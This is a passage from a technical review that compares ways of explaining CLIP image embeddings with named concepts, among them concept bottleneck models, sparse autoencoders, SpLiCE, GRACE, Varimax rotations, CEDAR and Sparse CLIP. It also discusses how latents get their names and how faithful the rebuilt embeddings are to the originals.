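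The table compares the method's accuracy with that of earlier bottleneck models, all using CLIP ViT-B/16. LaBo and the label-free model both get their concepts from GPT-3, and CDM also uses task-specific concepts. The linear probe is a linear classifier trained directly on CLIP features, without concepts.

| Accuracy (%) | ImageNet | Places365 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 80.2 | 55.1 | 96.2 | 83.1 |
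| Discover-then-Name | 79.5 | 55.1 | 96.0 | 82.1 |
| CDM | 79.3 | 52.6 | 95.3 | 80.5 |
| LaBo | 78.9 | not reported | 95.7 | 81.2 |
| Label-free model | 75.4 | 50.6 | 94.6 | 77.4 |

Discover-then-Name beat every earlier bottleneck model in this comparison and came within about one percentage point of the probe. Its largest gain was on Places365, a dataset of scenes such as kitchens and airports. Rao and colleagues suggest this is because CC3M covers the everyday objects in such scenes better than details like the body parts of animals. The margins on the other datasets are small, and many of the comparison figures come from earlier papers rather than new runs.

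Rao and colleagues call the method task-agnostic because it uses one dictionary for all four datasets. That is mostly fair, but they chose the ResNet-50 autoencoder's settings by how well its reconstructions performed in zero-shot classification on ImageNet. The chosen settings had the weakest sparsity penalty and the largest dictionary of those they tried, so choosing by accuracy can work against short explanations.

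### High accuracy does not show that the names are right

The classifier never uses the names. Shuffling the 8,192 names among the latents would change neither its predictions nor its accuracy, but it would make the explanations nonsense. The results in the table show that the latents preserve information useful for classification, but not whether the names describe that information. Rao and colleagues tested that separately by asking people to compare names with pictures.

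Even the evidence about the latents is weaker than it seems, because large concept sets make high accuracy easy. De Santis and colleagues cite studies in which classifiers with random words as concepts matched the accuracy of classifiers with meaningful ones. This can happen once the number of concepts exceeds roughly half the number of features in the original network, because an unrestricted linear classifier can then largely reconstruct those features, whatever the concepts mean. Discover-then-Name's ResNet-50 dictionary is well above this threshold, with eight times as many latents as the embedding has dimensions. Rao and colleagues did include a sparsity penalty on the classifier, but they chose its strength by validation accuracy from options that included zero.

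De Santis and colleagues therefore compared models at a fixed explanation length, adjusting each classifier until it took an average of five concepts to cover 95% of the total contributions to a class score. Under this limit, Discover-then-Name with ViT-B/16 reached 60.2% on ImageNet, slightly below the 62.2% of the label-free model with its preset list. On the 200 bird species in the CUB dataset, it reached 48.1%, compared with 58.1% for the label-free model. The comparison is not entirely even, because Discover-then-Name works only with CLIP, while the other models used networks trained as ordinary image classifiers. Still, it suggests that much of Discover-then-Name's accuracy depends on many small contributions. On their own datasets, Rao and colleagues could shorten explanations with only a small loss of accuracy. They concede that an autoencoder trained on CC3M finds few fine-grained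 concepts such as the parts of a bird, which would explain the poor result on CUB.

### How Matryoshka latents get their names

Zaigrajew and colleagues adopted the same naming rule for their CLIP autoencoder, with one addition. The closest word always exists, even when it is a bad match, so they accept a name only if it passes three checks:

- The cosine similarity between atom and word must exceed 0.42.
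- The best word must score at least twice as high as the second best.
- The word must be the closest one to that latent, because the list contains variants such as "bird" and "birdie".

Only 140 of the 6,144 latents (2.3%) in the sparser Matryoshka model had valid names, compared with 238 in a TopK autoencoder with 64 active latents and 29 in a ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty. The valid names included "smile", "trio" for groups of three, and "germany".

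These numbers probably understate how many latents people could name. The word list came from SpLiCE, whose caption vocabulary contains "blue", "blau" and "bleu". A latent that responds perfectly to blue could fail the second check because two of these words match it almost equally well. Zaigrajew and colleagues say that the vocabulary prevents firm conclusions.

The 0.42 cutoff also depends on whether the center b is subtracted from the word embeddings before they are compared with the atoms. Subtracting it would be natural because the atoms describe departures from b, but when Zaigrajew and colleagues did this, even the best matches scored only about 0.2. Leaving b in raised the scores of correct names to around 0.5, and for more than 95% of words the best-matching latent stayed the same. The ranking is therefore fairly robust, but the score is not an absolute measure of how well a name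 fits.

### Naming latents from their images

The other common way to name a latent is to collect inputs that activate it and have a language model describe what they share. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) applied this to CLIP in *Concepts from Representations*. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each dataset and took the 20 images that activated each latent most. Llama 3.2 Vision, a multimodal model, described each image in two stages. For a bird, it first identified the species and listed the visual features that supported its answer, then summarized the bird's appearance without naming the species. DeepSeek-V3, a text-only language model, used the descriptions to propose ten short captions for the latent, such as "a QWERTY keyboard layout" or "distinctive white stripes above eyes".

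DeepSeek-V3 also rated the captions from 1 to 10, and Gong and colleagues kept those that scored above 6. They then replaced the learned atoms with the text embeddings of a selection of these captions, so the autoencoder only supplies candidate vocabulary. With the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, the resulting classifier reached 70.0% on CIFAR-100 and 72.0% on CUB, compared with 67.5% and 68.4% for Discover-then-Name.

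The rating step weakens the original case for learning a dictionary. Gong and colleagues told the language model to prefer features relevant to the task and to avoid shortcuts such as unrelated backgrounds. If CLIP's embedding of a camel depends partly on the desert behind it, a filter that follows these instructions would remove "desert" from the vocabulary. The remaining concepts may make a more sensible classifier, but they are a worse record of what the embedding contains.

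De Santis and colleagues designed their naming procedure to produce more specific names. They gave GPT-4.1 ten images that activated a latent, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that did not, half of them random and half as similar as possible to the activating images. The non-activating images help because a name can fit every activating image and still be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a language-model latent that responded to "stop" only in phrases like "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automatic scoring method still gave a high score to an explanation that covered every "stop". Examples of "stop" that did not activate the latent would have exposed the mistake.

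Highlighting also caused some errors. In the skin-lesion pictures, GPT-4.1 seems to have overinterpreted the marked skin around moles and produced concepts about skin tone. De Santis and colleagues treat every name as a hypothesis. They have GPT-4.1 label up to about 1,000 images for each named concept, then train a new layer to predict those labels rather than using the latents directly as concept scores. Naming cost about $0.02 per concept and labeling another $0.14, or roughly $420 in total for the 2,648 concepts they used on ImageNet.

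The word whose text embedding is nearest to a latent's decoder atom describes what the latent adds to the rebuilt embedding, while the latent's top images show when the encoder activates it. Training encourages the two to match, but the encoder and decoder have separate weights, so a latent could respond mainly to airports while its atom points toward "plane". Rao and colleagues found a similar case, in which the "plane" latent was active for a picture of an airport terminal.

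Naming a learned feature from the images that activate it works better when the concept takes several words to describe, and it also works for networks that have no text encoder. But the describing model has to infer the concept from a small sample, usually the images that activate the feature most strongly, and weaker activations may have a different cause. Matching the feature to text embeddings avoids this sampling problem, but it depends on CLIP's alignment of images with text and can return only words from a given list.

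Neither method can name a concept for which the autoencoder has no latent. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder with 65,536 latents on internal CLIP activations for ImageNet pictures. They named each latent by comparing its activations across many images with lists of concepts. Between 27% and 45% of the concepts on two ImageNet-related lists matched no latent, although the autoencoder had more than eight times as many latents as the longer list had concepts.

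## Methods between the two positions

Several methods fall between a fixed word list and a large learned dictionary. Some keep the words but learn a mapping from them to image embeddings. These include GRACE, by Peirone and colleagues, and EXPLAIN-R, from *Advancing Interpretability of CLIP Representations with Concept Surrogate Model* (Hoang-Xuan, Wei and colleagues, 2025). Others learn the directions without adding dimensions. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical technique called Varimax, and *Conceptualizing Embeddings* (Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026) trains a rotation called CEDAR. *Sparse CLIP* changes CLIP's training so that the embeddings are sparse from the start.

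| Method | Atoms | How an image gets its code | Number of atoms | When names enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpLiCE | text embeddings | separate optimization | 15,000 | before fitting |
| GRACE | text embeddings, all rotated together | trained network | 18,490 for images | before fitting |
| EXPLAIN-R | words found in captions | trained from word counts | 18,490 for ImageNet | before fitting |
| Varimax | rotated singular vectors | dot products | at most the embedding's length | after fitting |
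| CEDAR | learned perpendicular axes | largest k coordinates | 768 | after fitting |
| Sparse CLIP | none, since the embedding is the code | CLIP's own encoder | 55,296 units | after training |
| Matryoshka autoencoder | learned directions | trained encoder | 6,144 | after fitting |

### Fixed words with a learned mapping

SpLiCE fits each image separately, so it can use any word that lowers the error for that image, however the word behaves elsewhere. Peirone and colleagues wanted one mapping that works for all images. GRACE computes it in three steps:

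aⱼ = hⱼ(z) · cos(z, cⱼ)

w = softmax(a/τ)

z̃ = wᵀCQ

The first line takes the cosine similarity between the image embedding z and the text embedding cⱼ of each word, then multiplies it by a gate hⱼ(z), a number between 0 and 1 that a small network computes from z. Without the gate, synonyms would score high together. Peirone and colleagues sorted a vocabulary into 120 clusters of related words and found that the top 25 concepts for a typical ImageNet class came from 16 clusters with the gate and 9 without it. The second line turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The third adds up the word embeddings, which are the rows of C, and applies a learned matrix Q.

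Softmax weights never reach zero, so a GRACE code is concentrated rather than strictly sparse. With a video vocabulary of 2,139 words, the 50 largest weights held 73% of the total. The larger image vocabulary should spread the weight further. At GRACE's temperature of 0.05, a best word with a cosine of 0.30 and a fully open gate would get e⁶, or about 400, times the weight of a word with a closed gate. If more than 18,000 other words had closed gates, the best word would get only about 2% of the total weight.

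The matrix Q has to carry text embeddings into the region where image embeddings lie. SpLiCE deals with the modality gap by subtracting averages, whereas GRACE turns the whole set of words at once. Q is orthogonal, meaning that QQᵀ is the identity matrix, so the dot product of any two words stays the same:

(cᵢQ)·(cⱼQ) = cᵢQQᵀcⱼᵀ = cᵢ·cⱼ

Suppose the vectors for "dog" and "puppy" are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), with a cosine of 0.8. Rotating both by 90 degrees gives (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8), and their cosine is still 0.8. An unrestricted linear map could leave "dog" where it is and move "puppy" to (0, 1), which would reduce their cosine to 0. The rebuilt embedding might be more accurate, but the vector for "puppy" would no longer have the meaning it had in CLIP's text encoder.

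Peirone and colleagues tested this on ConVisBench, a set of 610 video pairs whose similarity people had rated in five respects, such as location and main action. They measured how well the distance between two videos' codes tracked those ratings. The correlation was 0.54 with no map, 0.51 with the orthogonal map and 0.48 with an unrestricted linear one. Using no map gave the codes that best matched people's ratings but the least faithful embeddings, and the orthogonal map is a compromise between matching the ratings and keeping the embeddings faithful.

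GRACE's training loss has four terms, none of which directly asks for an exact copy of the embedding:

- **Retrieval** requires each rebuilt embedding to be closer to its own original than to the other originals in the batch. It has the same form as CLIP's loss, with original image embeddings in place of captions.
- **Isometry** penalizes the squared difference between cos(z̃ᵢ, z̃ⱼ) and cos(zᵢ, zⱼ) for every pair of images. If a dog photograph and a wolf photograph have a cosine of 0.8, their rebuilt versions should too. Turning all the rebuilt embeddings by the same angle would satisfy this term, but a large turn would fail the retrieval term.
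- **Sparsity** minimizes (1 − ω) Σⱼ log(wⱼ + ε), where ω lies between 0 and 1 and ε is a small constant. SpLiCE's penalty would have no effect here because the weights always sum to 1. The logarithm favors uneven weights: it totals −1.39 for two weights of 0.5 and −2.41 for weights of 0.9 and 0.1.
- **Consistency** pulls together the codes of images in the same category and pushes apart those of images in different categories.

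GRACE needs category labels for training because of its consistency term, but it doesn't need concept labels. For images, Peirone and colleagues used the ImageNet classes. They found that "tokyo" was the strongest concept for rickshaws and that "chile" and "indonesia" ranked high for volcanoes. They interpret these results as correlations between objects and places, but the consistency term may strengthen such associations because it rewards different codes for different classes. The effect could be small, since adding the term hardly changed how well the codes separated types of activity in videos.

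On ConVisBench with the larger vocabulary, GRACE's codes had an average correlation of 0.56 with human ratings, compared with 0.51 for SpLiCE's. GRACE's biggest leads were on main subjects (0.61 against 0.48) and location (0.56 against 0.44), while SpLiCE did better on main objects (0.62 against 0.59). GRACE was trained on 3.8 million video clips, with a consistency term based on scenario labels such as cooking and sports. This training probably helped it recognize similar settings, so its lead probably doesn't come only from a better way of decomposing embeddings.

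EXPLAIN-R gets its evidence for each word from outside CLIP. In the version that Peirone and colleagues reproduced, the captioning model BLIP-2 generates ten captions per image, and the evidence for a word is the share of captions that contain it. EXPLAIN-R then trains a surrogate embedding, which is a weighted sum of concepts and should behave like the original embedding. For each image, a softmax turns the embedding's cosine similarities with all the captions in a batch into probabilities. The loss measures how much the surrogate's probabilities differ from the original's, and makes the same comparison for each caption across the images in the batch.

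This makes it hard to tell what CLIP detects. A BLIP-2 caption may include a leash that CLIP's embedding barely encodes, or omit a watermark that strongly affects it. When Peirone and colleagues replaced the caption words with the words closest to CLIP's image embedding, EXPLAIN-R's predictions matched CLIP's more often on all seven benchmarks. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues report that people found the explanations from their method more relevant, complete and useful than the alternatives. However, caption words are likely to suit a photograph whether or not CLIP's embedding encodes what they describe.

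*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) presents EZPC, a method that learns a projection from CLIP's embedding space to a set of concepts and applies it to both images and text. EZPC can therefore describe a class name and an image in the same terms, which suits zero-shot classification better than describing the image alone.

All of these methods still depend on their concept lists. Peirone and colleagues got similar results on most tests when they swapped one caption-based vocabulary for another, but they acknowledge that some concepts may be missing from the list or hard to describe in words. They leave to future work the part of the embedding that words can't express.

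### New axes in the same space

Kubaty and colleagues argue that CLIP's space has enough dimensions, and that its coordinates are hard to interpret mostly because the axes point in unhelpful directions. Suppose dog photographs lie at (0.71, 0.71) and beach photographs at (0.71, −0.71). Both coordinates are nonzero for every photograph, so neither has a clear meaning. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes one coordinate nonzero only for dogs and the other only for beaches, without losing any information.

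Perpendicular axes also remove the ambiguity in SpLiCE's codes. With a full set of such axes, each embedding has exactly one code, and each weight is the dot product of the embedding with that axis. An extra phrase can't reduce the weight on "grass" because no further perpendicular axis can be added. The choice of axes is still ambiguous, since any rotation of them also reconstructs the embeddings perfectly. Zhao and colleagues and Kubaty and colleagues use different rules to choose a rotation.

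Zhao and colleagues start with a singular value decomposition, which finds the k perpendicular directions that capture the most variation in a table of image embeddings. It writes the table as A ≈ UDVᵀ, where the columns of V are the directions, D contains their strengths and U says how much of each direction every image has. These directions are often mixtures of concepts. Varimax, which Henry Kaiser published in 1958 for factor analysis, then looks for the rotation R that maximizes

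Σₗ [ (1/n) Σᵢ zᵢₗ⁴ − ((1/n) Σᵢ zᵢₗ²)² ]

where zᵢₗ is the loading, or weight, of image i on rotated direction l. The fourth power rewards loadings that are either large or close to zero. In the example with dogs and beaches, the fourth powers of a dog photograph's coordinates add up to 0.5 before the turn and 1 after it.

The new loadings are Z = UDR and the new directions are Y = VR. Multiplying them gives ZYᵀ = UDRRᵀVᵀ = UDVᵀ, the same reconstruction as the unrotated decomposition, so any gain in readability from Varimax doesn't reduce accuracy. But most loadings are small rather than zero, so dropping them to shorten an explanation would lose some of the embedding.

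A rotation algorithm will return axes even for pure noise, so Zhao and colleagues first test whether any directions stand out. If none do, rotating the data shouldn't change its statistical properties. They measure directional structure with the best score Varimax can reach and with kurtosis, which is high when most values are near the average and a few are extreme. To find the range expected by chance, they repeatedly give each image's vector its own random rotation and recompute both measures. The measures for ImageNet embeddings were far outside this range. Those for embeddings of 10,000 white-noise images were within it (p = 0.62 for kurtosis and 0.81 for Varimax), as were those for vectors of random numbers (p = 0.55 and 0.60).

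The test is a useful control that researchers could also use for sparse autoencoders and SpLiCE. It rejects only the hypothesis that CLIP's embeddings have no preferred directions at all, which was never very plausible. Two clusters of images would be enough to produce a positive result, so the test doesn't show which directions are real or whether they match human concepts.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, Varimax recovers the true concept directions, apart from their order and signs. Each concept's loadings must have higher kurtosis than a normal distribution, which is reasonable for concepts that are absent from most pictures. The loadings of different concepts must also be statistically independent, which is much less realistic, since photographs of surfboards often include the sea. Finally, the true directions must be perpendicular, and there can be no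 more of them than CLIP has dimensions. Another theorem gives a minimum reconstruction error for word lists that can't express the true concepts.

Zhao and colleagues name a direction with the sentences whose embeddings score highest on it, drawn from the pool that Gandelsman and colleagues compiled. For one direction, which they picked by hand, they got four descriptions of butterflies feeding. The sentences for a direction from the unrotated decomposition mixed a butterfly with a rain barrel and a room divider. For a direction they picked at random, the sentences described drumsticks, bassoon reeds, a pencil factory and a screwdriver set. A reader has to infer what these have in common, which may be a long, thin shape.

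CEDAR chooses its axes by how well a few of them can rebuild an embedding. It subtracts the average embedding b, applies an orthogonal matrix U, keeps the k coordinates with the largest absolute values, and reverses the first two steps:

ẑ = U⁻¹ Πₖ(U(z − b)) + b

Here Πₖ sets all but the k largest coordinates to zero. Training adjusts U to minimize the error. Because U is orthogonal, it can't stretch individual coordinates, so the only way to reduce the error is to concentrate each embedding's content in fewer of them. Training starts with all the coordinates and gradually reduces k to 10. It then draws k at random between 1 and 19 so that the axes aren't fitted to a single code length. Finally, each axis gets the word with the closest text embedding, as in Discover-then-Name.

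Kubaty and colleagues compared CEDAR with a Matryoshka autoencoder in two user studies, using embeddings from CoCa, a model related to CLIP that also generates captions. In the first, 23 participants saw a list of five concepts from each method for each of eight images and rated which list they preferred. They favored CEDAR, many of them strongly. In the second, 22 participants saw eight images with three concepts from each method mixed together (for one image, CEDAR's were "trees", "water" and "boat") and selected all the relevant ones. They selected two or three concepts much more often from CEDAR's set than from the autoencoder's, from which they mostly selected one or none.

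A third study, with 21 participants and ten images, tested captions from a different model. For each image, a text decoder generated one caption from the full embedding, one from the embedding after CEDAR had cut it to a few coordinates, and one from the embedding cut without the rotation. Participants rated CEDAR's captions almost as highly as those from the full embeddings, while the captions made without the rotation rarely described the picture. This is good evidence, independent of the names given to the coordinates, that the rotation gathers useful content into a few of them.

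The first two studies are harder to interpret. They are small, and Kubaty and colleagues report no significance tests. Participants judged words, so they would have rejected a good direction that had a bad name. In CLIP, Zaigrajew and colleagues accepted names for only 2.3% of the latents in their sparser Matryoshka model. If the autoencoder's lists included the closest word for every active latent, however poor the match, participants' preferences may reflect the names as much as the directions.

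The results also don't settle whether CLIP has enough dimensions for its concepts. Kubaty and colleagues found that when they allowed a large reconstruction error, CEDAR needed about as few active coordinates as autoencoders with eight times as many atoms, but it did worse than several of them when they required a smaller error. One would expect this if a rotation can give the broadest concepts their own axes but has too few left for the finer ones.

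Rotations also bring back negative weights. Both Varimax and CEDAR allow an image to lie at the negative end of an axis, and CEDAR keeps a coordinate if it is large in either direction. One CEDAR axis is named "printer", but the name describes only the positive end. Bhalla and colleagues' objection to minus "tiger" also applies to minus "printer". An autoencoder avoids the problem by using separate latents for the two ends.

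A single word may also be too little to describe either end of an axis. Gentile and colleagues use weighted lists of phrases to describe directions in CLIP's weights. Such lists could also label the axes of a rotation, but the labels would still depend on a word list.

### Sparsity built into training

In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues train a new CLIP whose embeddings are readable without a separate decomposition. They change the architecture in two ways: they make the last layer 72 times wider, so an embedding has 55,296 numbers instead of 768, and they add a ReLU that sets negative values to zero. The loss is still CLIP's comparison of images with captions, with no decoder or reconstruction error.

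This loss has no sparsity term, but nonnegativity encourages sparsity. When no coordinate is negative, two embeddings have a dot product of zero only if they share no active units. Training lowers the similarity of mismatched pairs, which pushes unrelated pictures and captions toward different units. Qin and colleagues relate this to a result that contrastive learning with nonnegative embeddings is equivalent to nonnegative matrix factorization, a classical way of splitting data into additive parts. In small experiments, ReLU gave better accuracy than an L1 penalty or TopK, both of which made the embeddings very sparse from the start of training. Capping how sharply the loss separates good and bad matches also reduced the number of active units, although Qin and colleagues cannot fully explain why.

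Most Sparse CLIP units respond to both images and words, which is the method's main attraction. Papadimitriou and colleagues had found that most latents in sparse autoencoders trained on ordinary CLIP embeddings responded to only one of the two. Researchers can therefore name a Sparse CLIP unit after the words that activate it most, out of a list of 98,619, without having to bridge a modality gap. One unit responded to British currency, buildings and food, and its top words were mostly names of cities. The names still require some interpretation, but people can check them against the unit's top images.

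Qin and colleagues also measured how similar the images that activate a given unit are. The average cosine similarity on ImageNet was 0.56 for the sparser of their two main models and 0.52 for two existing autoencoders, compared with 0.49 for the dataset as a whole. The improvement is modest, and the measure doesn't test whether the units' names are accurate. The codes are still long, with about 340 active units for an ImageNet image.

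Because the units exist throughout training, Qin and colleagues could follow how they changed. Most already responded to both images and words after 1% of training, but their meanings could still shift: one unit's changed from goatees to Ryan Gosling and then to David Beckham. A unit's name is therefore valid only for one version of the model, even when the units are part of the model itself.

This approach also involves a choice between words and learned units. *Sparse CLIP* describes an earlier model that projected images and text into a space with one dimension per vocabulary word. The dimensions had names from the start, but Qin and colleagues argue that the vocabulary kept the model from representing ideas its words don't cover.

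Sparse CLIP matched an ordinary CLIP trained on the same data in zero-shot classification but did worse at matching pictures with captions. Qin and colleagues suspect that its units mostly represent a picture's main subject, while captions often mention several things. The wider layer adds 14% to the image encoder's parameters, so part of the accuracy may come from the added capacity. Training it also takes so much memory that 72 was the largest expansion the team could fit on 80-gigabyte graphics cards.

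Sparse CLIP's larger drawback is that it can't explain an existing CLIP model. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their findings about the sparse model don't transfer directly to ordinary CLIP models. Someone who wants to know why a classifier built on OpenAI's CLIP confuses camels with deserts could replace the encoder with Sparse CLIP's and retrain the classifier, but the explanation would then apply to the new system.

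## How much of the embedding each approach keeps

Researchers use three measures to judge how well a short code preserves a CLIP embedding. Reconstruction fidelity measures how close the rebuilt vector is to the original. Papers report it as cosine similarity or as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the average squared error divided by the average squared distance of the embeddings from their mean. Task accuracy is the share of images for which the rebuilt embedding gives the correct answer. Prediction faithfulness is the share for which it gives the same answer as the original embedding, right or wrong.

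A high score on one measure doesn't guarantee a high score on the others. Suppose CLIP classifies 60 of 100 images correctly, and the rebuilt embeddings also get 60 right. If only 20 images are classified correctly by both, the rebuilt embeddings agree with CLIP on just 20% of the images despite having the same accuracy.

EXPLAIN-R takes its words from machine-written captions. Peirone and colleagues report that its rebuilt embeddings found the right MSCOCO photograph for a caption 47.4% of the time, compared with 47.5% for CLIP's own embeddings, but its prediction faithfulness at the top rank was only 39.7%. On Flickr30k, another set of captioned photographs, a version of EXPLAIN-R trained on that set ranked a correct caption first for 74.5% of the pictures, compared with 67.2% for CLIP. To outperform CLIP, the rebuilt embeddings must contain something CLIP's embeddings lacked, probably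 information from the captions.

Cosine similarity can also be misleading, because image embeddings all point in roughly the same direction. Liang and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.47 between the embeddings of different photographs. At that value, the average image embedding has a cosine of about 0.69 (√0.47) with a typical photograph's embedding, even though it contains nothing specific to that photograph. Cosines between centered embeddings, which have the average subtracted, are lower but more informative.

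### Words against random and learned atoms

Bhalla and colleagues ran an experiment in which the measures gave opposite results. They built three dictionaries of 15,000 atoms each for the same CLIP model, OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32. The first held SpLiCE's words, the second held random directions, and the third held atoms optimized to fit MSCOCO image embeddings. They then reconstructed image embeddings from each dictionary at a range of code lengths.

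The words often did no better than the random directions on cosine similarity, but they did significantly better than both other dictionaries on zero-shot accuracy. The pattern was similar for a second model, OpenAI's ResNet-50 version of CLIP, with a vocabulary of 10,000 single words.

A moderate cosine on centered embeddings is no evidence that the atoms are meaningful, because random atoms can reach one too. Among 15,000 random directions in 512 dimensions, the 20 closest to a given embedding would each have a cosine of about 0.15 with it, and a weighted sum of those 20 would reach about 0.55.

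The shared text encoder also partly explains the zero-shot result. It embeds both the class names and SpLiCE's atoms, so the few atoms in a SpLiCE code almost inevitably represent directions in which texts differ. Atoms fitted to images represent the directions in which images vary most, and some of that variation doesn't affect which class name matches. The word dictionary would therefore have an advantage in this test even if both dictionaries preserved the same amount of what a person would call meaning.

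Retrieval results were more mixed. Bhalla and colleagues matched images and captions within subsets of 1,024 MSCOCO examples. The word vocabulary did best when few atoms were active, but above 30 active atoms the image-fitted dictionary was slightly better at finding an image from its caption. Its atoms had the advantage of being fitted to the same photograph collection.

### Noise or usable information

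Bhalla and colleagues attribute the low cosine similarity to non-semantic content, such as lighting and camera angle, which does not affect the choice between class names.

Zhao and colleagues disagree, arguing that SpLiCE loses a substantial part of the embedding's information and that this loss hurts performance on tasks such as zero-shot classification.

The experiment with three dictionaries can't settle this, because accuracy on a list of object names tests only the directions in which those names differ. The number of dogs in a photograph and what they are doing are meaningful to a viewer, but they don't affect whether "dog" is the right label. Matching photographs with captions is a harder test because captions mention such details.

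Peirone and colleagues report both kinds of test for the original CLIP ViT-B/32. In the table, "same" means prediction faithfulness, and the retrieval columns are based on only the top-ranked result.

| Embedding (all figures in %) | ImageNet: correct | ImageNet: same | Flickr30k, image to text: correct | Flickr30k, image to text: same | MSCOCO, text to image: correct | MSCOCO, text to image: same |
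|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 61.9 | – | 67.2 | – | 47.5 | – |
| SpLiCE | 42.9 | 51.3 | 36.4 | 40.3 | 29.9 | 38.3 |
| EXPLAIN-R | 50.8 | 50.2 | 45.7 | 44.5 | 47.4 | 39.7 |
| GRACE | 48.0 | 60.2 | 48.5 | 55.2 | 33.6 | 47.4 |

SpLiCE kept 69% of CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet but only 54% of its success at picking a correct caption for a Flickr30k photograph. It still ranked a correct caption among the first ten for 75.4% of the photographs, compared with 93.8% for CLIP. SpLiCE's words seem to preserve a photograph's general subject but lose the details that distinguish, say, one beach scene from another.

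These figures favor Zhao and colleagues' reading. If the missing part were only lighting and camera angle, removing it should have left most predictions unchanged, but SpLiCE changed almost half of them on ImageNet. SpLiCE agreed with CLIP on 51.3% of the images but was right on only 42.9%, so both gave the same wrong answer on at least 8.4%. A faithful explanation should repeat CLIP's mistakes, even though doing so lowers its accuracy.

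The methods in the table also rank differently on accuracy and faithfulness. On ImageNet, EXPLAIN-R was more accurate than GRACE but much less faithful. When EXPLAIN-R took its words from CLIP's image embedding instead of captions, its faithfulness on ImageNet rose from 50.2% to 67.7%, above GRACE's, while its accuracy rose by less than two points.

A model's choices can change much more than its accuracy does. In one video test, a model had to choose which of five clips matched a description. With SpLiCE codes of about 42 words, average accuracy fell only from 61.3% to 56.8%, but nearly 30% of the choices changed (faithfulness was 70.4%).

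All these tests compare the rebuilt embeddings with the original class sentences and captions, without any retraining. A poor score shows that this comparison no longer works well, but a classifier retrained on the codes might recover some of the loss, because it could learn to correct a distortion that is consistent across images.

### Why SpLiCE also recovers everything

Bhalla and colleagues report other results that seem to contradict the 42.9%. With 512 active words, SpLiCE's ImageNet accuracy was 55.2%, the same as that of the unaltered CLIP embeddings. SpLiCE scored slightly higher than CLIP on CIFAR-100 (76.8% versus 75.0%) and on MIT States, a set of objects in various conditions (47.4% versus 46.9%).

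Most of the difference comes from the length of the code. The CLIP embeddings here have 512 numbers, so a code of 512 words is no shorter than the embedding it describes. By Carathéodory's theorem, any vector in a 512-dimensional space that is a sum of atoms with nonnegative weights is also such a sum of at most 512 of them. Random directions would also allow full recovery with 512 atoms, because 15,000 of them almost certainly surround the origin and can therefore reach any vector with nonnegative weights. Full recovery with 512 words shows that the vocabulary can reconstruct the embedding, but it isn't evidence that a code short enough for a person to read can do so.

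Even then the copy wasn't exact. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 1.8 points higher than CLIP's, so some predictions had changed.

At more readable lengths, the loss depends heavily on the task. With 20 to 35 words, Bhalla and colleagues measured these accuracies:

| Dataset | Content | CLIP | SpLiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | ten broad classes | 96% | 96% |
| SUN397 | scenes | 67% | 66% |
| Caltech101 | objects | 90% | 86% |
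| VOC2007 | everyday objects | 92% | 83% |

These losses are all much smaller than the 19 points that SpLiCE lost on ImageNet in the later comparison. Peirone and colleagues report SpLiCE's code length only for their video tests, where it was about 38 to 42 words. If the image codes were similarly long, sparsity alone can't explain why SpLiCE lost so much more on ImageNet than on SUN397.

The vocabulary probably accounts for much of the rest. ImageNet has many animal classes such as "red-breasted merganser", which two common words can't express, and Bhalla and colleagues got significantly better results after adding the class names to the list. Results on flower species also suggest that the vocabulary matters. SpLiCE agreed with CLIP on only 26.1% of the pictures in Flowers102, compared with 51.8% of the pictures of dishes in Food101.

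The two papers also use different prompts and model weights. Bhalla and colleagues used OpenCLIP's weights and the single prompt "A photo of a {}", which gave 55.2% on ImageNet before any decomposition. The later comparison used the original CLIP and started from 61.9%. The drop from 61.9% to 42.9% is a fair measure of SpLiCE's loss in that setting, whereas comparing 42.9% with 55.2% would mix the effect of the decomposition with the effects of the model and prompt.

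When Peirone and colleagues gave GRACE a 15,000-entry vocabulary from the same LAION captions as SpLiCE's, it agreed with CLIP on 59.9% of ImageNet pictures, against SpLiCE's 51.3%. Vocabulary therefore doesn't explain why SpLiCE trailed GRACE. But GRACE's weights never reach zero, so words beyond its top 20 also contributed to the 59.9%.

### Sparse autoencoders at stated lengths

Published fidelity figures for sparse autoencoders are much higher, but many come from very long codes. Zaigrajew and colleagues compared several kinds of sparse autoencoder, each with 6,144 latents, on CLIP ViT-L/14 embeddings of ImageNet images. To measure faithfulness, they trained a linear classifier on the original embeddings and counted how often it made the same prediction from the rebuilt ones.

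| Autoencoder | Active latents per image | Variance unexplained | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, set to 64 | about 310 | 17.2% | 93.0% |
| TopK, set to 256 | about 610 | 1.1% | 98.7% |
| Matryoshka, favoring short codes | about 1,050 | 0.7% | 98.7% |
| Matryoshka, equal weights | about 1,550 | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| ReLU, stronger penalty | about 2,160 | 0.4% | 99.4% |

The second column follows from the share of zeros that Zaigrajew and colleagues report. The share reported for the TopK models doesn't fit their settings, since a model limited to 64 active latents should have 99% zeros rather than 95%. With either number, the TopK model set to 256 matched the sparser Matryoshka model's 98.7% with a shorter code.

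The three longest codes are longer than the 768-number embedding, so their near-perfect scores resemble SpLiCE's recovery at 512 words. Zaigrajew and colleagues also rebuilt embeddings from only the strongest latents. With the fewest latents, the Matryoshka model was slightly worse than a TopK model trained with 32. As they added more, the Matryoshka model overtook the TopK model, because the TopK model stopped improving soon after 32.

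The 93.0% in the first row also isn't comparable with SpLiCE's 51.3%, because it comes from a larger CLIP model and a classifier trained on ImageNet labels, whose decisions probably change less easily than those of zero-shot classification.

Kubaty and colleagues made a better comparison of short codes. They trained four autoencoders and CEDAR, their rotation method, on ImageNet embeddings from CLIP ViT-L/14. They set small activations to zero until every method had the same reconstruction error, then counted the activations that remained. One of the autoencoders was BatchTopK, a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents over a batch, so a complicated picture can use more latents than a simple one.

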